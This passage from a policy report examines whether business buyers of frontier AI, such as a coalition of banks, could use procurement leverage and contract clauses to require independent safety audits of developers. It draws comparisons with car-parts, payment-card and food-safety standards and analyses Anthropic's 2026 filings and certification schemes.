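By the early 1990s European carmakers were developing similar standards, so suppliers that sold on both sides of the Atlantic again faced several sets of rules. ISO/TS 16949 combined much of QS-9000 with the European requirements, and Quality Magazine's *Big Three Set Deadline* reports that the American companies set their suppliers a deadline for switching to it. BSI's *ISO/TS 16949 Automotive Quality Management* lists nine carmakers behind the standard, including BMW, Volkswagen, Renault and Fiat, along with national trade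 associations. The carmakers and associations formed the International Automotive Task Force (IATF), whose current standard is IATF 16949.

A parts maker that refuses quality certification loses the chance to sell to many carmakers. BSI's *IATF 16949:2016 Automotive Quality Management* says that much of the automotive supply chain requires it, so the requirement also reaches firms that sell only to other suppliers.

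The carmakers clearly got suppliers to adopt a common standard, but it is harder to say whether the standard made cars better. In a joint statement, the three American companies listed benefits such as more consistent oversight of registrars, better auditor training and worldwide acceptance of the standard. Such improvements in checking may be real, but none of these accounts measures whether parts had fewer defects, and several come from companies that sell certification. Even a measured fall in defects would be hard to credit to the standard, because carmakers were also trying to improve quality in other ways at the time.

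In frontier AI, a few developers sell to a very large number of companies. This is nearly the opposite of the car industry, where three carmakers bought from a very large number of parts makers. A developer that lost one bank as a customer would still have plenty of others, while a parts maker that lost Chrysler, Ford and General Motors might have had hardly any American carmakers left to sell to.

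The suppliers' motive may apply better to AI developers. If fifty banks each send a developer a different questionnaire, the developer could save a lot of work by answering just one. It might therefore ask for a common standard, as the parts makers did, but it would probably ask for an easy one.

### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets rules for how companies that handle card payments protect card data. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard support the standard. They act as gatekeepers, because they control a payment system that shops need in order to sell to their customers. They aren't buyers in the ordinary sense, since they buy nothing from the shops that must follow the standard.

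A card network can make a much stronger threat than a clothing brand. The brand can withdraw only its own orders, but the network can cut a shop off from every customer who wants to pay with its card. The network doesn't need those customers to join a coalition, pay for audits or even know the standard exists, so the free-rider problem among the ten buyers in the earlier example hardly arises.

The card networks acted because thieves were stealing card data, which costs banks money and can make people less willing to use cards. At first each network ran its own security programme, much as the carmakers had done with quality. The networks published a joint standard in 2004, and in 2006 five networks (American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa) founded a council to maintain it.

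How much checking a shop faces depends mostly on how many card payments it takes. The largest shops generally need a formal assessment, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. The card networks impose the rules on the banks that process the payments, and those banks impose them on shops by contract, much like a flow-down clause. A shop that refuses can face fines and eventually lose the ability to take cards.

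Even this threat didn't produce full compliance quickly. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, studied 200 assessments and found that only 22% of organisations complied at their initial assessment, according to IAPP's *PCI DSS security compliance often unmet* (2010). Many of the others had partly complied, since only 11% met less than half of the testing procedures, according to Security Magazine's *Report shows organizations still challenged by PCI security compliance requirements*.

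Verizon also compared the compliance of breached organisations, which its investigators recorded at the end of each investigation, with the results of ordinary assessments of its customers. Breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant.

For illustration, suppose that 400 of 1,000 companies comply, and that thieves break into 50 of the 1,000. If the breached companies are half as likely as the average company to comply, 10 of the 50 comply and 40 don't. The breach rate is then 2.5% among the 400 compliant companies and about 6.7% among the other 600. If compliance caused that difference, its effect would be large.

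The standard may not have caused all of the difference. Companies that pay for an assessment may also be more careful in other ways, and an investigator who knows that thieves got in will probably search harder for faults than an assessor on an ordinary visit.

The council that runs the standard has argued that a fully compliant company can't suffer a breach, so any company that does must not have been compliant (Vijayan, 2015). By that reasoning, no breach could ever show that the standard had failed. Vijayan notes that the claim had some support from Verizon's preliminary results, in which no breached company had fully complied at the time of the incident.

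But this could happen partly by chance if few companies comply fully on any given day. If 20% do, and compliance makes no difference to security, a group of ten breached companies would contain no compliant ones about 11% of the time. For a group of thirty, the figure is about 0.1%, so the strength of Verizon's evidence depends heavily on how many breaches it studied.

A survey of 670 security practitioners, announced in Imperva and the Ponemon Institute's *New Study Finds PCI DSS Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* (2011), had similar results. According to Dark Reading's coverage, 63% of compliant organisations had suffered no more than one breach, compared with 22% of non-compliant ones. Yet 88% of respondents didn't support the claim that compliance reduces breaches. They may have been wrong, or they may have known that better-run companies tend both to comply and to avoid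 breaches.

Verizon and Imperva both sell security services, and neither could assign compliance at random as Boudreau assigned the committee programme. Based on their results, compliant companies probably suffer fewer breaches, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the standard.

In AI, cloud providers resemble the card networks more closely than banks do. One cloud provider could require every developer it hosts to meet a safety standard without first organising thousands of business users. But unlike Visa, which doesn't compete with the shops it regulates, the major cloud providers compete with the developers they host.

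PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body for testing and auditing AI. It suggests they could learn from payments standards, which turn broad questions of trust into testable technical requirements. This is good advice about how to write a standard, but the card networks also had power over the companies that had to follow those standards. If AI developers set up their own body, they would be writing their own rules, which is closer to shops writing the card rules. They also still disagree over who should evaluate models and how often.

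### Food

Large retailers such as Walmart and Target now require their suppliers to obtain food safety certificates. *Predicting Foodborne Disease Outbreaks with Food Safety Certifications* (Zheng, Gracia and Hu, 2023) links this requirement to a rise in food recalls. A recall can hurt a retailer even when a supplier caused the problem, because shoppers may lose trust in other products on the same shelves.

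The Consumer Goods Forum, a coalition of major retailers and food manufacturers, established the Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) in May 2000, according to *Signaling Food Safety* (Lim, Zheng and Ollinger, 2026), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. GFSI sets requirements that separate certification programmes must meet, so that a retailer can accept a certificate from any of them. It does not certify anyone itself.

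Every programme that GFSI recognises must require food producers to have a management system, suitable hygiene practices and a hazard plan setting out where contamination could happen and how they will control it. But GFSI sets no limit on how often the finished food may contain dangerous bacteria.

Independent auditors visit the producers, usually once a year. The BRCGS programme requires at least one unannounced audit every three years, while the SQF programme sends auditors back after six months if a producer scores badly.

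Producers can sell food without certification, but not to retailers that require it. This requirement has been enough to make certification widespread. Lim and colleagues report that more than half of US poultry processing plants were certified in 2023–24. They also cite a survey in which producers gave customer demand as their main reason for seeking certification, ahead of improving their own business.

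Lim and colleagues examined whether certified poultry is safer by combining the certificates with government tests of raw poultry from 592 plants between October 2023 and March 2024. There were 13,837 tests for *Salmonella* and 7,519 for *Campylobacter*, another common cause of food poisoning. In their main statistical model, they analyzed both tests on a sample together and adjusted for product type and plant size.

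Certified products were 4–6 percentage points less likely to test positive for *Salmonella*, a notable difference given the average rate of 8.4%. For *Campylobacter*, products with either of the two common certificates, BRCGS and SQF, showed no statistically significant improvement over uncertified ones. Products with a third certificate, FSSC 22000, had a rate 14 percentage points lower, but only two plants in the data held that certificate.

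Lim and colleagues compared plants at a single point in time, so plants that were already cleaner may simply have been more willing to seek a certificate. Much of the long-term improvement in poultry also came before certification was widespread. The share of young chicken carcasses that tested positive for *Salmonella* fell from 16.3% in 2005 to 3.5% in the year to April 2025. It dropped sharply after the government decided in 2008 to publish which plants met its standard, although the decision hardly affected the worst performers.

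Zheng and colleagues compared the number of certified sites in each US state with the number of people who fell ill in outbreaks from 2015 to 2020, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes. For four of the private programmes, having more certified sites was associated with fewer illnesses. They found a similar pattern for two certificates in European countries.

This measures something closer to what people want from a food standard, but its link to certification is weak. A certified farm in California may sell lettuce in Ohio, so the certificate appears in California's figures while the illness it prevents would appear in Ohio's.

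The industry's own claims are more impressive but less reliable. The Consumer Goods Forum (2012) announced that a study of 174 Walmart suppliers, commissioned by Walmart, showed that certification led to safer food. In WATTAgNet's *Global Food Safety Initiative improves food safety and efficiency*, a Tyson Foods executive who sat on GFSI's board said that Walmart's recalls had fallen by 31% since its own-brand suppliers became certified. Recalls could have fallen for other reasons, perhaps even because companies were missing more problems. The executive also said that fewer duplicate audits saved Cargill $15 million a year and Tyson $2 million. Those savings give producers a reason to favor the scheme whether or not it makes food safer.

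An AI standard could easily end up like GFSI's. It might require every developer to have a frontier safety framework, a risk register and an annual audit, without setting a level of danger at which the developer must withhold a model. Rivals would find such a standard easier to agree on, and it might help a little, as GFSI's seems to have done with *Salmonella*.

Some food buyers have asked suppliers for more than a certificate. Lim and colleagues report that Walmart requires poultry suppliers to cut *Salmonella* by 99.99%, a target Walmart chose itself. A bank could also add a stricter test to a common AI standard, but it would first need a measure of dangerous AI behaviour that it trusted as much as Walmart trusts a bacteria count.

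### How frontier AI compares

In all four industries, the companies that had to meet the standard paid for much of the work. Suppliers could save money when one audit replaced several, as Cargill and Tyson did, but garment factories had to pay for repairs while their customers pushed prices down. None of the buyers shared the cost the way customers of the chip-equipment maker ASML once helped fund its research. AI developers are in a stronger bargaining position than garment factories, so buyers might have to pay a larger share.

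A public disaster helps buyers agree on common standards, but it isn't necessary. The clothing brands formed their groups after more than a thousand people died, while the carmakers had no comparable shock and acted partly because separate systems wasted everyone's time. AI buyers may find it easier to start by reducing that kind of waste than to wait for a disaster. But a standard designed to save time may do little for safety. Buyers that act together also have to consider competition law, which caused trouble for the advertisers' alliance GARM.

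In every case, the companies setting the standard could exclude those that refused it. Carmakers, retailers and clothing brands could switch to other suppliers, and the card networks could manage without any one shop. This power is probably the hardest part for business users of frontier AI to copy, because they have far fewer suppliers to choose from.

The table gives a rough judgement of each case. The judgement for frontier AI applies when the buyers are ordinary companies, such as the bank, asking for developer-level safeguards.

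| Case | Concentration of buyers | Shared, visible loss | Measurable requirements | Credible exclusion | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh garment factories | High, once buyers had formed two groups | High: 1,134 deaths in one collapse | High for buildings, lower for safety committees | High: the Alliance suspended 179 factories | Mostly factories, while many buyers paid lower prices |
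| QS-9000 and IATF 16949 | High: three carmakers at first, nine later | Low: scattered defects and duplicate audits | High: over 100 requirements added to ISO 9001 | High: suppliers could lose their main customers | Suppliers, with some savings from a single standard |
| PCI DSS | Very high, but the networks are gatekeepers | Medium: card fraud and data breaches | High: 12 detailed requirements | High: a shop could lose card payments | Mostly shops and other companies that handle card data |
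| Global Food Safety Initiative | Medium: many retailers, some of them very large | Medium: recalls and outbreaks, often hard to trace | Medium: procedures, but no limits on bacteria in finished food | Medium: producers can sell to other buyers | Producers, with some savings on audits |
| Frontier AI | Low: many business users and few developers | Low to medium: much of the harm could fall on outsiders | Low to medium: many safeguards are inside the developer | Low, unless at least one developer accepts the standard | Unsettled, but buyers may have to share the cost |

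## How much bargaining power do business customers have over frontier AI developers?

The bank's threat to leave works only if losing the bank's business would hurt the developer financially. The accounts in Anthropic's October 2026 filing are the best evidence so far of how much a frontier developer depends on its customers.

### How much developers depend on large customers

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of it comes from businesses. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a private research firm's profile that draws on the company's filings, puts usage-based charges at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year and subscriptions at 21%. This split is only a rough guide to the business share, because companies also buy subscriptions for their staff.

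Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million each. The larger group includes more than half of the Fortune 500. The five biggest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, with none providing more than 10%.

Anthropic's reliance on its biggest customers seems to be falling. In 2025, two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Sacra's figures imply that the top five customers together accounted for 21% by the third quarter of 2026.

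Anthropic doesn't name these customers. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) cites an earlier report in The Information that some investors thought the top two were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If that guess is right, the customers with the most power over Anthropic are software firms that build its models into their own products.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because it hasn't published accounts. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Mills (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop* in September that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter equals $40 billion a year, so either sales rose steeply towards the end of the quarter or the two figures measure different things.

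These revenues don't show each company's share of the business market, because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys $1 of AI use this way, Anthropic records the whole dollar and OpenAI records only its own cut of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Usage figures don't show it either. In one week of August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. But OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, the small units of text they process, and a cheap model can process a great many tokens for little money.

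Anthropic's contracts appear to favor buyers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of these payments come due in the year after September 2026. By comparison, Anthropic had only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

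Losing many customers at once would be a serious problem for Anthropic, but not an immediate one. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the company's share sale left it with about $230 billion in cash. That is more than three times those payments, so Anthropic could hold out for a long time before it had to give in to customers' demands, although it would still lose profit when a customer left.

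Anthropic is also trying to make it harder for customers to leave. Kahn reports that it offers cheaper tokens to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. A bank that accepts the discount loses most of its ability to threaten to leave until the contract ends, so it should ask for the audit it wants before signing.

### What makes it easier to leave

Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and shift work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. Cursor and GitHub Copilot let their users choose the model. If the bank already uses one developer for customer letters and another for software, it can move some work between them without starting a new relationship.

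Some business customers have moved a lot of their spending from one AI developer to another. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its model budget to OpenAI after Anthropic, its supplier, launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Spellbook made the change because of this competition, not over safety.

Buyers have also obtained lower prices without forming a coalition. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. In June, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called companies' worries about their AI bills "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Developers respond to price competition, and a bank can judge prices far more easily than developers' internal safety practices. A bank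 with some bargaining power may also prefer to use it to get a discount.

Buyers can also use open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so a customer can run the model itself or pay any of several companies to run it. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released one called Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the American company Fireworks offers it on US servers without keeping customers' data. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model. An open-weight model helps the bank bargain if it does a job such as searching old contracts well enough for the bank to move that job to it, even if the best closed models are better.

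However, this option is much less useful for securing some developer-level safeguards. Suppose the bank leaves because a developer won't accept an audit of how it protects its weights from theft. If the bank moves to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it swaps possibly weak protection for none. The developer could reasonably doubt that the bank cared about weight security. The threat to leave makes more sense when the bank wants a lower price or better handling of its data.

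Besides money, some buyers have data that developers want. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* explains that banks' years of lending decisions, fraud investigations and risk assessments could help developers build better financial tools. A bank could offer access to these records in return for an audit, which might work better than a threat. But the developer could then sell the improved tools to the bank's competitors. The advantage also may not last, because developers are looking for ways to acquire industry expertise without direct access to such data.

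### What makes it harder to leave

A bank can often redirect a simple request from one model to another by changing a few lines of software, but an AI agent is harder to move. Anthropic's Managed Agents service, for instance, supplies the environment an agent runs in, its tools and permissions, and a record of its unfinished work. To switch, the bank would have to rebuild these elsewhere and test the new agent before trusting it with customers' accounts.

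In ITPro's article, Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software firm EA Global AI, advises buyers to secure the right to export their prompts, workflows and evaluations as well as their data. This is good advice even for a bank with no interest in safety standards. That right also makes the bank's threat to leave more credible, and unlike an audit, it doesn't require the developer to change how it trains or protects its models.

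ITPro also reports a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. In it, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Executives may not know how well their companies would cope, but a recent shutdown suggests that some would cope much better than others. Over the summer, Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone because of an order to block foreign nationals from using them. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation firm Avantra, says teams that had planned for such a loss barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble.

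Only the bank in the first group can make a believable threat, because the bank in the second would mostly hurt itself by following through. Developers may know which kind of bank they are dealing with, since they can see how much each customer uses their tools.

### Scarce capacity and fast growth

A developer loses little when a customer leaves if it can resell the computing capacity that customer used, and capacity is currently scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, identifies as the cause of its return to an operating loss. Short-term capacity costs more than capacity booked in advance, so if a few large customers had left in July, Anthropic could have rented less of it and recovered part of its loss.

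The shortage goes beyond one company. Anthropic says chip manufacturer TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's AI investigation, writes that demand for Nvidia's high-end training chips substantially exceeds supply.

Fast growth adds to the developers' advantage. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that for every $100 customers had spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even counting those that had cut back or left. But a new customer makes up for a lost one only when the developer is short of capacity. If it has spare machines, it could have served both, so it still loses the old customer's profit.

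Buyers' bargaining power could therefore improve quite suddenly. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter, while its commitments to buy or lease computing capacity reached roughly $895 billion, about half of it for the years before 2031. If that capacity arrives after demand has slowed, Anthropic will have to pay for it without customers waiting to use it. It has some room to adjust, since it can cancel one computing deal with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Still, a coalition that asked for an audit during a glut would have a much better chance of getting one than a coalition that asked today.

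### When the developer chooses the customer

With the most sensitive models, buyers often seek access and the developer decides whether to grant it. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 widely but offers Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model with different safeguards, only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life-sciences work. OpenAI also limits access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

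A bank that wants to use one of these models to find vulnerabilities in its own software must first persuade the developer to grant it access, so it is in a poor position to demand an audit at the same time. The access restrictions may well be good for safety, but they give the developer more power over the customers that understand security best.

Developers may also be willing to drop large customers. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intends to end Cursor's access to its models. SpaceX also owns the developer of the rival Grok models, so OpenAI may be dropping Cursor mainly because it now belongs to a competitor. A buyer that doesn't compete with OpenAI, such as a bank, is less likely to lose access.

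Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7–2.3 billion. That is more than most groups of buyers could threaten to withdraw. Anthropic would lose some of this revenue by enforcing its rules more strictly, but the estimate doesn't show how much it will give up.

JPMorgan blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude in June 2026, after a similar move by Goldman Sachs in April, according to *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026). These blocks count as buyer power only if the banks wanted Anthropic to change something, and there is no good reason to assume that they did. A block in a single territory could equally reflect local rules or Anthropic's own limits on where people may use its models.

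### Cloud providers as buyers

Many companies buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from Anthropic. These sellers bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

These sales don't appear in the figures for Anthropic's largest customers. If three cloud providers resell 48% between them, at least one must account for 16% or more, yet Anthropic says that no customer exceeds 10%. It must therefore be counting the companies that buy through the cloud providers as its customers. The concentration figures understate how much Anthropic depends on a few companies.

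Buying through a cloud provider is convenient for the bank but weakens its bargaining position. The bank's contract may be mainly with the provider, which didn't train the model and can't give an auditor access to Anthropic's laboratories. If the bank switches from Claude to another model on the same platform, the provider keeps the bank as a customer and still collects a fee. It therefore has little reason to pass on the bank's complaint unless many other customers share it.

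A cloud provider could instead set its own condition and refuse to list any model whose developer hasn't passed a safety audit. It would have unusually strong bargaining power because it also supplies developers with computing capacity. Anthropic says that moving its work to other suppliers would be costly and slow. It has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, in addition to large commitments to Amazon and Microsoft.

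But those commitments also make the cloud providers dependent on Anthropic. A provider that drove Anthropic away would risk losing some of that income and the fees it earns from reselling Claude. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including the cloud providers, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. The provider's customers might also move to a competing cloud to keep using Claude. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so driving it away would hurt their own investment.

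A milder threat would be more believable. The provider could give audited models a better position in its catalogue, or let its salespeople discount them. Anthropic already worries that cloud providers will favour their own models in these ways, so it presumably thinks such methods matter.

### Which buyers could credibly threaten to leave?

The table below repeats the earlier compliance calculation with more realistic amounts. It keeps two of the invented numbers, a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of sales and a compliance cost of $200 million a year. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue serving customers' requests in the first half of 2026, so its profit could be as high as 85 cents on each dollar of direct sales, which would raise every loss in the table by 70%.

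The spending figures are also illustrative. A large firm that spends $20 million a year would be among Anthropic's roughly 250 biggest customers. The coalition has twenty banks that spend $50 million each. The other two rows are based on annual revenue of about $68 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. One shows an average top-five customer, and the other shows a cloud provider that handles a third of the resold sales.

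| Buyer | Yearly spending | Loss if 30% likely to leave, no sales replaced | Loss if 30% likely to leave, 90% replaced | Loss if certain to leave, no sales replaced | Loss if certain to leave, 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | $20 million | $3 million | $0.3 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Twenty banks together | $1 billion | $150 million | $15 million | $500 million | $50 million |
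| One of the five largest customers | $2.85 billion | $430 million | $43 million | $1.4 billion | $140 million |
| One cloud provider | $10.9 billion | $1.6 billion | $160 million | $5.4 billion | $540 million |

A Fortune 500 company is used to being an important customer, but to Anthropic it mostly isn't one. Although the single firm can leave more easily than anyone else in the table, Anthropic would lose little if it did. Even if its departure were certain and nobody took its place, the loss would be a twentieth of the cost of complying.

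The twenty banks could get Anthropic to accept the audit, but only under narrow conditions. If Anthropic thinks there is only a 30% chance that they will leave, it should refuse. If they have bound themselves to leave together and Anthropic has no other use for the capacity, it should accept, but at present it probably does have another use. When Anthropic can replace 90% of the lost sales, even a coalition that is certain to leave would have to spend more than $4 billion a year to make refusing cost more than accepting. The banks also need another developer to accept the audit first, so that they have a supplier to switch to.

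One of Anthropic's five largest customers could have more bargaining power alone than all twenty banks together, but again only if Anthropic couldn't replace most of the lost sales. If the largest customers are companies that make coding tools, their users will judge those tools mainly on how well they write software. These companies would take a large commercial risk by dropping a strong model over a safeguard that mostly protects other people.

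Only the cloud provider passes the test in three of the table's four columns. The table probably overstates the provider's power as a reseller, since customers who want Claude could buy it directly or through another cloud, and Anthropic would save the provider's fee. But the table omits the provider's power over computing capacity. Cloud providers are therefore the buyers most able to force a common standard on frontier developers, though their motives for doing so are among the most mixed.

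All of this assumes that the standard is cheap to meet. A rule that made Anthropic hold back a new model until it passed a test could cost much more than an audit. If the delay reduced one quarter's revenue by 10%, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion of sales and $850 million of profit. The threat of losing the twenty banks couldn't outweigh that loss, even if they were certain to leave and no other customers replaced them. The banks might be able to get a developer's safety practices inspected, but they would need to spend far more with the developer to make it stop when the inspector found something wrong.

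## How would a safety requirement be written into a purchase and checked?

Suppose the twenty banks in the last example have enough bargaining power to get an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. Their lawyers still have to write that requirement into the contract, and it can be weakened or dropped at almost every stage of a purchase.

### From tender to contract

A large purchase often starts with a tender, a document that describes what the buyer wants and invites suppliers to make offers. The bank can reject any offer without the audit, or it can award points for the audit, as it does for price and performance.

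Points are easier for a purchasing department because they never leave it without a supplier, but they let a developer make up for a missing audit with a lower price. Suppose the bank gives up to 40 points for price, 40 for performance, 15 for data security and 5 for the audit. An audited developer scores 30, 35, 12 and 5, for a total of 82. A rival with no audit scores 36, 37, 12 and 0, for a total of 85, and wins.

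Next, the bank's security staff send each developer a questionnaire. If they ask whether an outsider assesses the company's safety practices, a developer can truthfully answer yes if a consultant once tested one product. The staff would learn more by asking for the auditor's name, the date of the audit, the standard used, the systems covered, and a copy of the report. Even good answers may be of little use later unless the contract makes them binding.

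If the bank buys directly from the developer, the main clause might read:

> The Developer shall have an independent auditor assess its practices against [the named standard] at least once every twelve months, and within sixty days of releasing a new frontier model. The audit shall cover the protection of model weights, testing before internal use, and the internal use of unreleased models. The Developer shall give the Customer the auditor's report, including any failures, within thirty days.

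If the requirement didn't name a standard, the developer could decide what the audit measures. The developer could also submit only the model that the bank buys, while its own researchers work with a newer one, unless the requirement covered models used internally.

But the clause has a large gap, because it requires an audit but not a good result. The bank could add a sentence requiring the developer to correct any serious failure within ninety days. Developers would probably resist this sentence more than any other, since they might have to delay a model or take one off the market to comply.

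### When the seller is a software firm

Now suppose the bank buys its loan assistant from a software firm, which gets the underlying model through a cloud provider. The audit requirement must then pass through three contracts to reach the developer: the bank's with the software firm, the firm's with the cloud provider, and the provider's with the developer. If each contract has a 70% chance of including the requirement unchanged, the requirement has only about a 34% chance of reaching the developer intact.

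The software firm has good reason to weaken the requirement. It may be a much smaller customer than the bank, so it has little hope of getting the developer to agree, and it doesn't want to break its own contract when the developer refuses. It might promise only "reasonable efforts" to obtain the audit, or send the bank a certificate for its own working practices. Buyers probably lose the requirement most often at this step, because they receive a valid certificate that covers the software firm instead of the developer.

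Instead of the usual flow-down clause, the bank could ask the software firm for promises it can keep without negotiating with any developer. The firm could promise to use models only from developers that have a current audit against the named standard, to give thirty days' notice before it changes model, and to let the bank leave without charge if it switches to a model from an unaudited developer. This requires at least one developer to have passed the audit and published the result.

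The notice period matters because the model may change after the bank signs, as has happened with some features of Microsoft's apps. A supplier can also add an AI feature to software the bank bought years ago, and there may then be no tender, no questionnaire and nobody whose job is to ask about the developer.

### Evidence, renewal and breach

When the audit report arrives, the bank should check which company, systems and months it covers, and what the auditor could not examine. It also needs to know when the report stops being reliable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change their models and the software around them. They want findings to expire automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. A bank could do this by requiring a new review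 after a major release or a serious incident, as well as the yearly audit.

Renewal is the bank's best chance to insist on a safety requirement, but it needs the audit report before it decides whether to renew. If a contract renews automatically on 1 January unless the bank gives ninety days' notice, the bank must decide by 3 October, so an audit report due in December would come too late.

If the developer never delivers the audit, the bank could sue, but courts generally award damages only for the customer's own loss, and the bank may have lost nothing. If thieves steal the developer's weights and use them to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers the loss but usually can't sue under the bank's contract.

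A price cut until the report arrives is a more believable threat than ending the contract, which the developer knows would hurt the bank too. At 5%, a bank spending $50 million a year would withhold $2.5 million, and all twenty would withhold $50 million. The price cut doesn't give the banks more bargaining power before the contract is signed. By the earlier figures, a developer that can resell 90% of its capacity loses only $50 million if all twenty leave, so it wouldn't sign a contract that could cost it more. But once it has signed, the banks would actually use the price cut.

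Banks with long contracts could also ask to be released from their minimum spending commitment if the developer misses an audit. The developer would keep the contract, but the bank could start moving work to a rival without paying both companies for the same work.

### How AI purchases go in practice

Much of this assumes that the buyer is careful and the supplier answers its questions. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees involved in buying or governing technology in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates where they could get them. Five of the seven cities couldn't build AI themselves.

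The cities bought AI under general purchasing rules, which also apply to pencils and school buses. Many checks apply only above a certain price, so employees could acquire free or cheap AI without them. Similarly, if a bank's full review starts at $50,000 a year, a department could buy 100 chatbot subscriptions at $30 a month each, or $36,000 a year, without sending the vendor a questionnaire.

Some cities had added questions about AI to their purchasing process, but many vendors did not cooperate with employees' efforts to understand and reduce harms. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors knew far more about their systems than the cities did, and employees felt they lacked leverage over vendors. The cities also needed help to ask more of vendors and to monitor systems after buying them.

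The study is small and leans towards large cities that the researchers could reach through their own contacts. It doesn't include the vendors' accounts, and its definition of AI covers many tools unrelated to frontier developers. A large bank also spends more on AI than most cities. Still, if vendors often refuse to explain a product to a paying customer, requests to inspect the product's developer are likely to fail more often.

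Companies seem to get better answers when they ask about familiar business risks. In *Audits, not essays*, Voica describes what customers ask Synthesia, the AI-generated video company where he is head of corporate affairs. They want to see its AI controls, proof that someone has audited them, and an account of which outside companies handle which data. They don't ask for its views on artificial general intelligence. These conversations used to take months, but Voica reports that purchases went significantly faster after Synthesia became certified to an international AI standard in 2024.

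Voica has an interest in promoting his company's certificate and gives no figures. But it makes sense that a supplier would accept an audit that helps it close sales sooner, even if no customer has threatened to leave. However, these customers ask a product-level question about where their data goes, rather than how the developers behind the product protect their model weights. Voica himself thinks frontier developers face different risks and may need different rules.

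### Which standard could the contract name?

Synthesia's certificate was for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard covers areas such as risk assessment, data quality and responsibility for AI systems over their lifetime. A certification firm checks whether the organisation has a working management system, normally with a full audit every three years and shorter visits in between. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified to the same standard.

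An organisation seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. It can also leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it explains why they don't apply. The standard does not set a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. Like the food safety certificates, the certificate is mainly a check on procedures.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls over data and computer systems, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, accuracy of processing, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the controls are suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over several months, so the bank should ask for Type 2. The report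 could cover the systems that store a developer's weights, but only if the developer includes them. It wouldn't normally cover whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance. Auditors review the controls around an agent, and testers try to make it leak data, give harmful answers or misuse its tools. The bank would learn a good deal about its loan assistant from these checks, but very little about what the developer does with a model before selling it.

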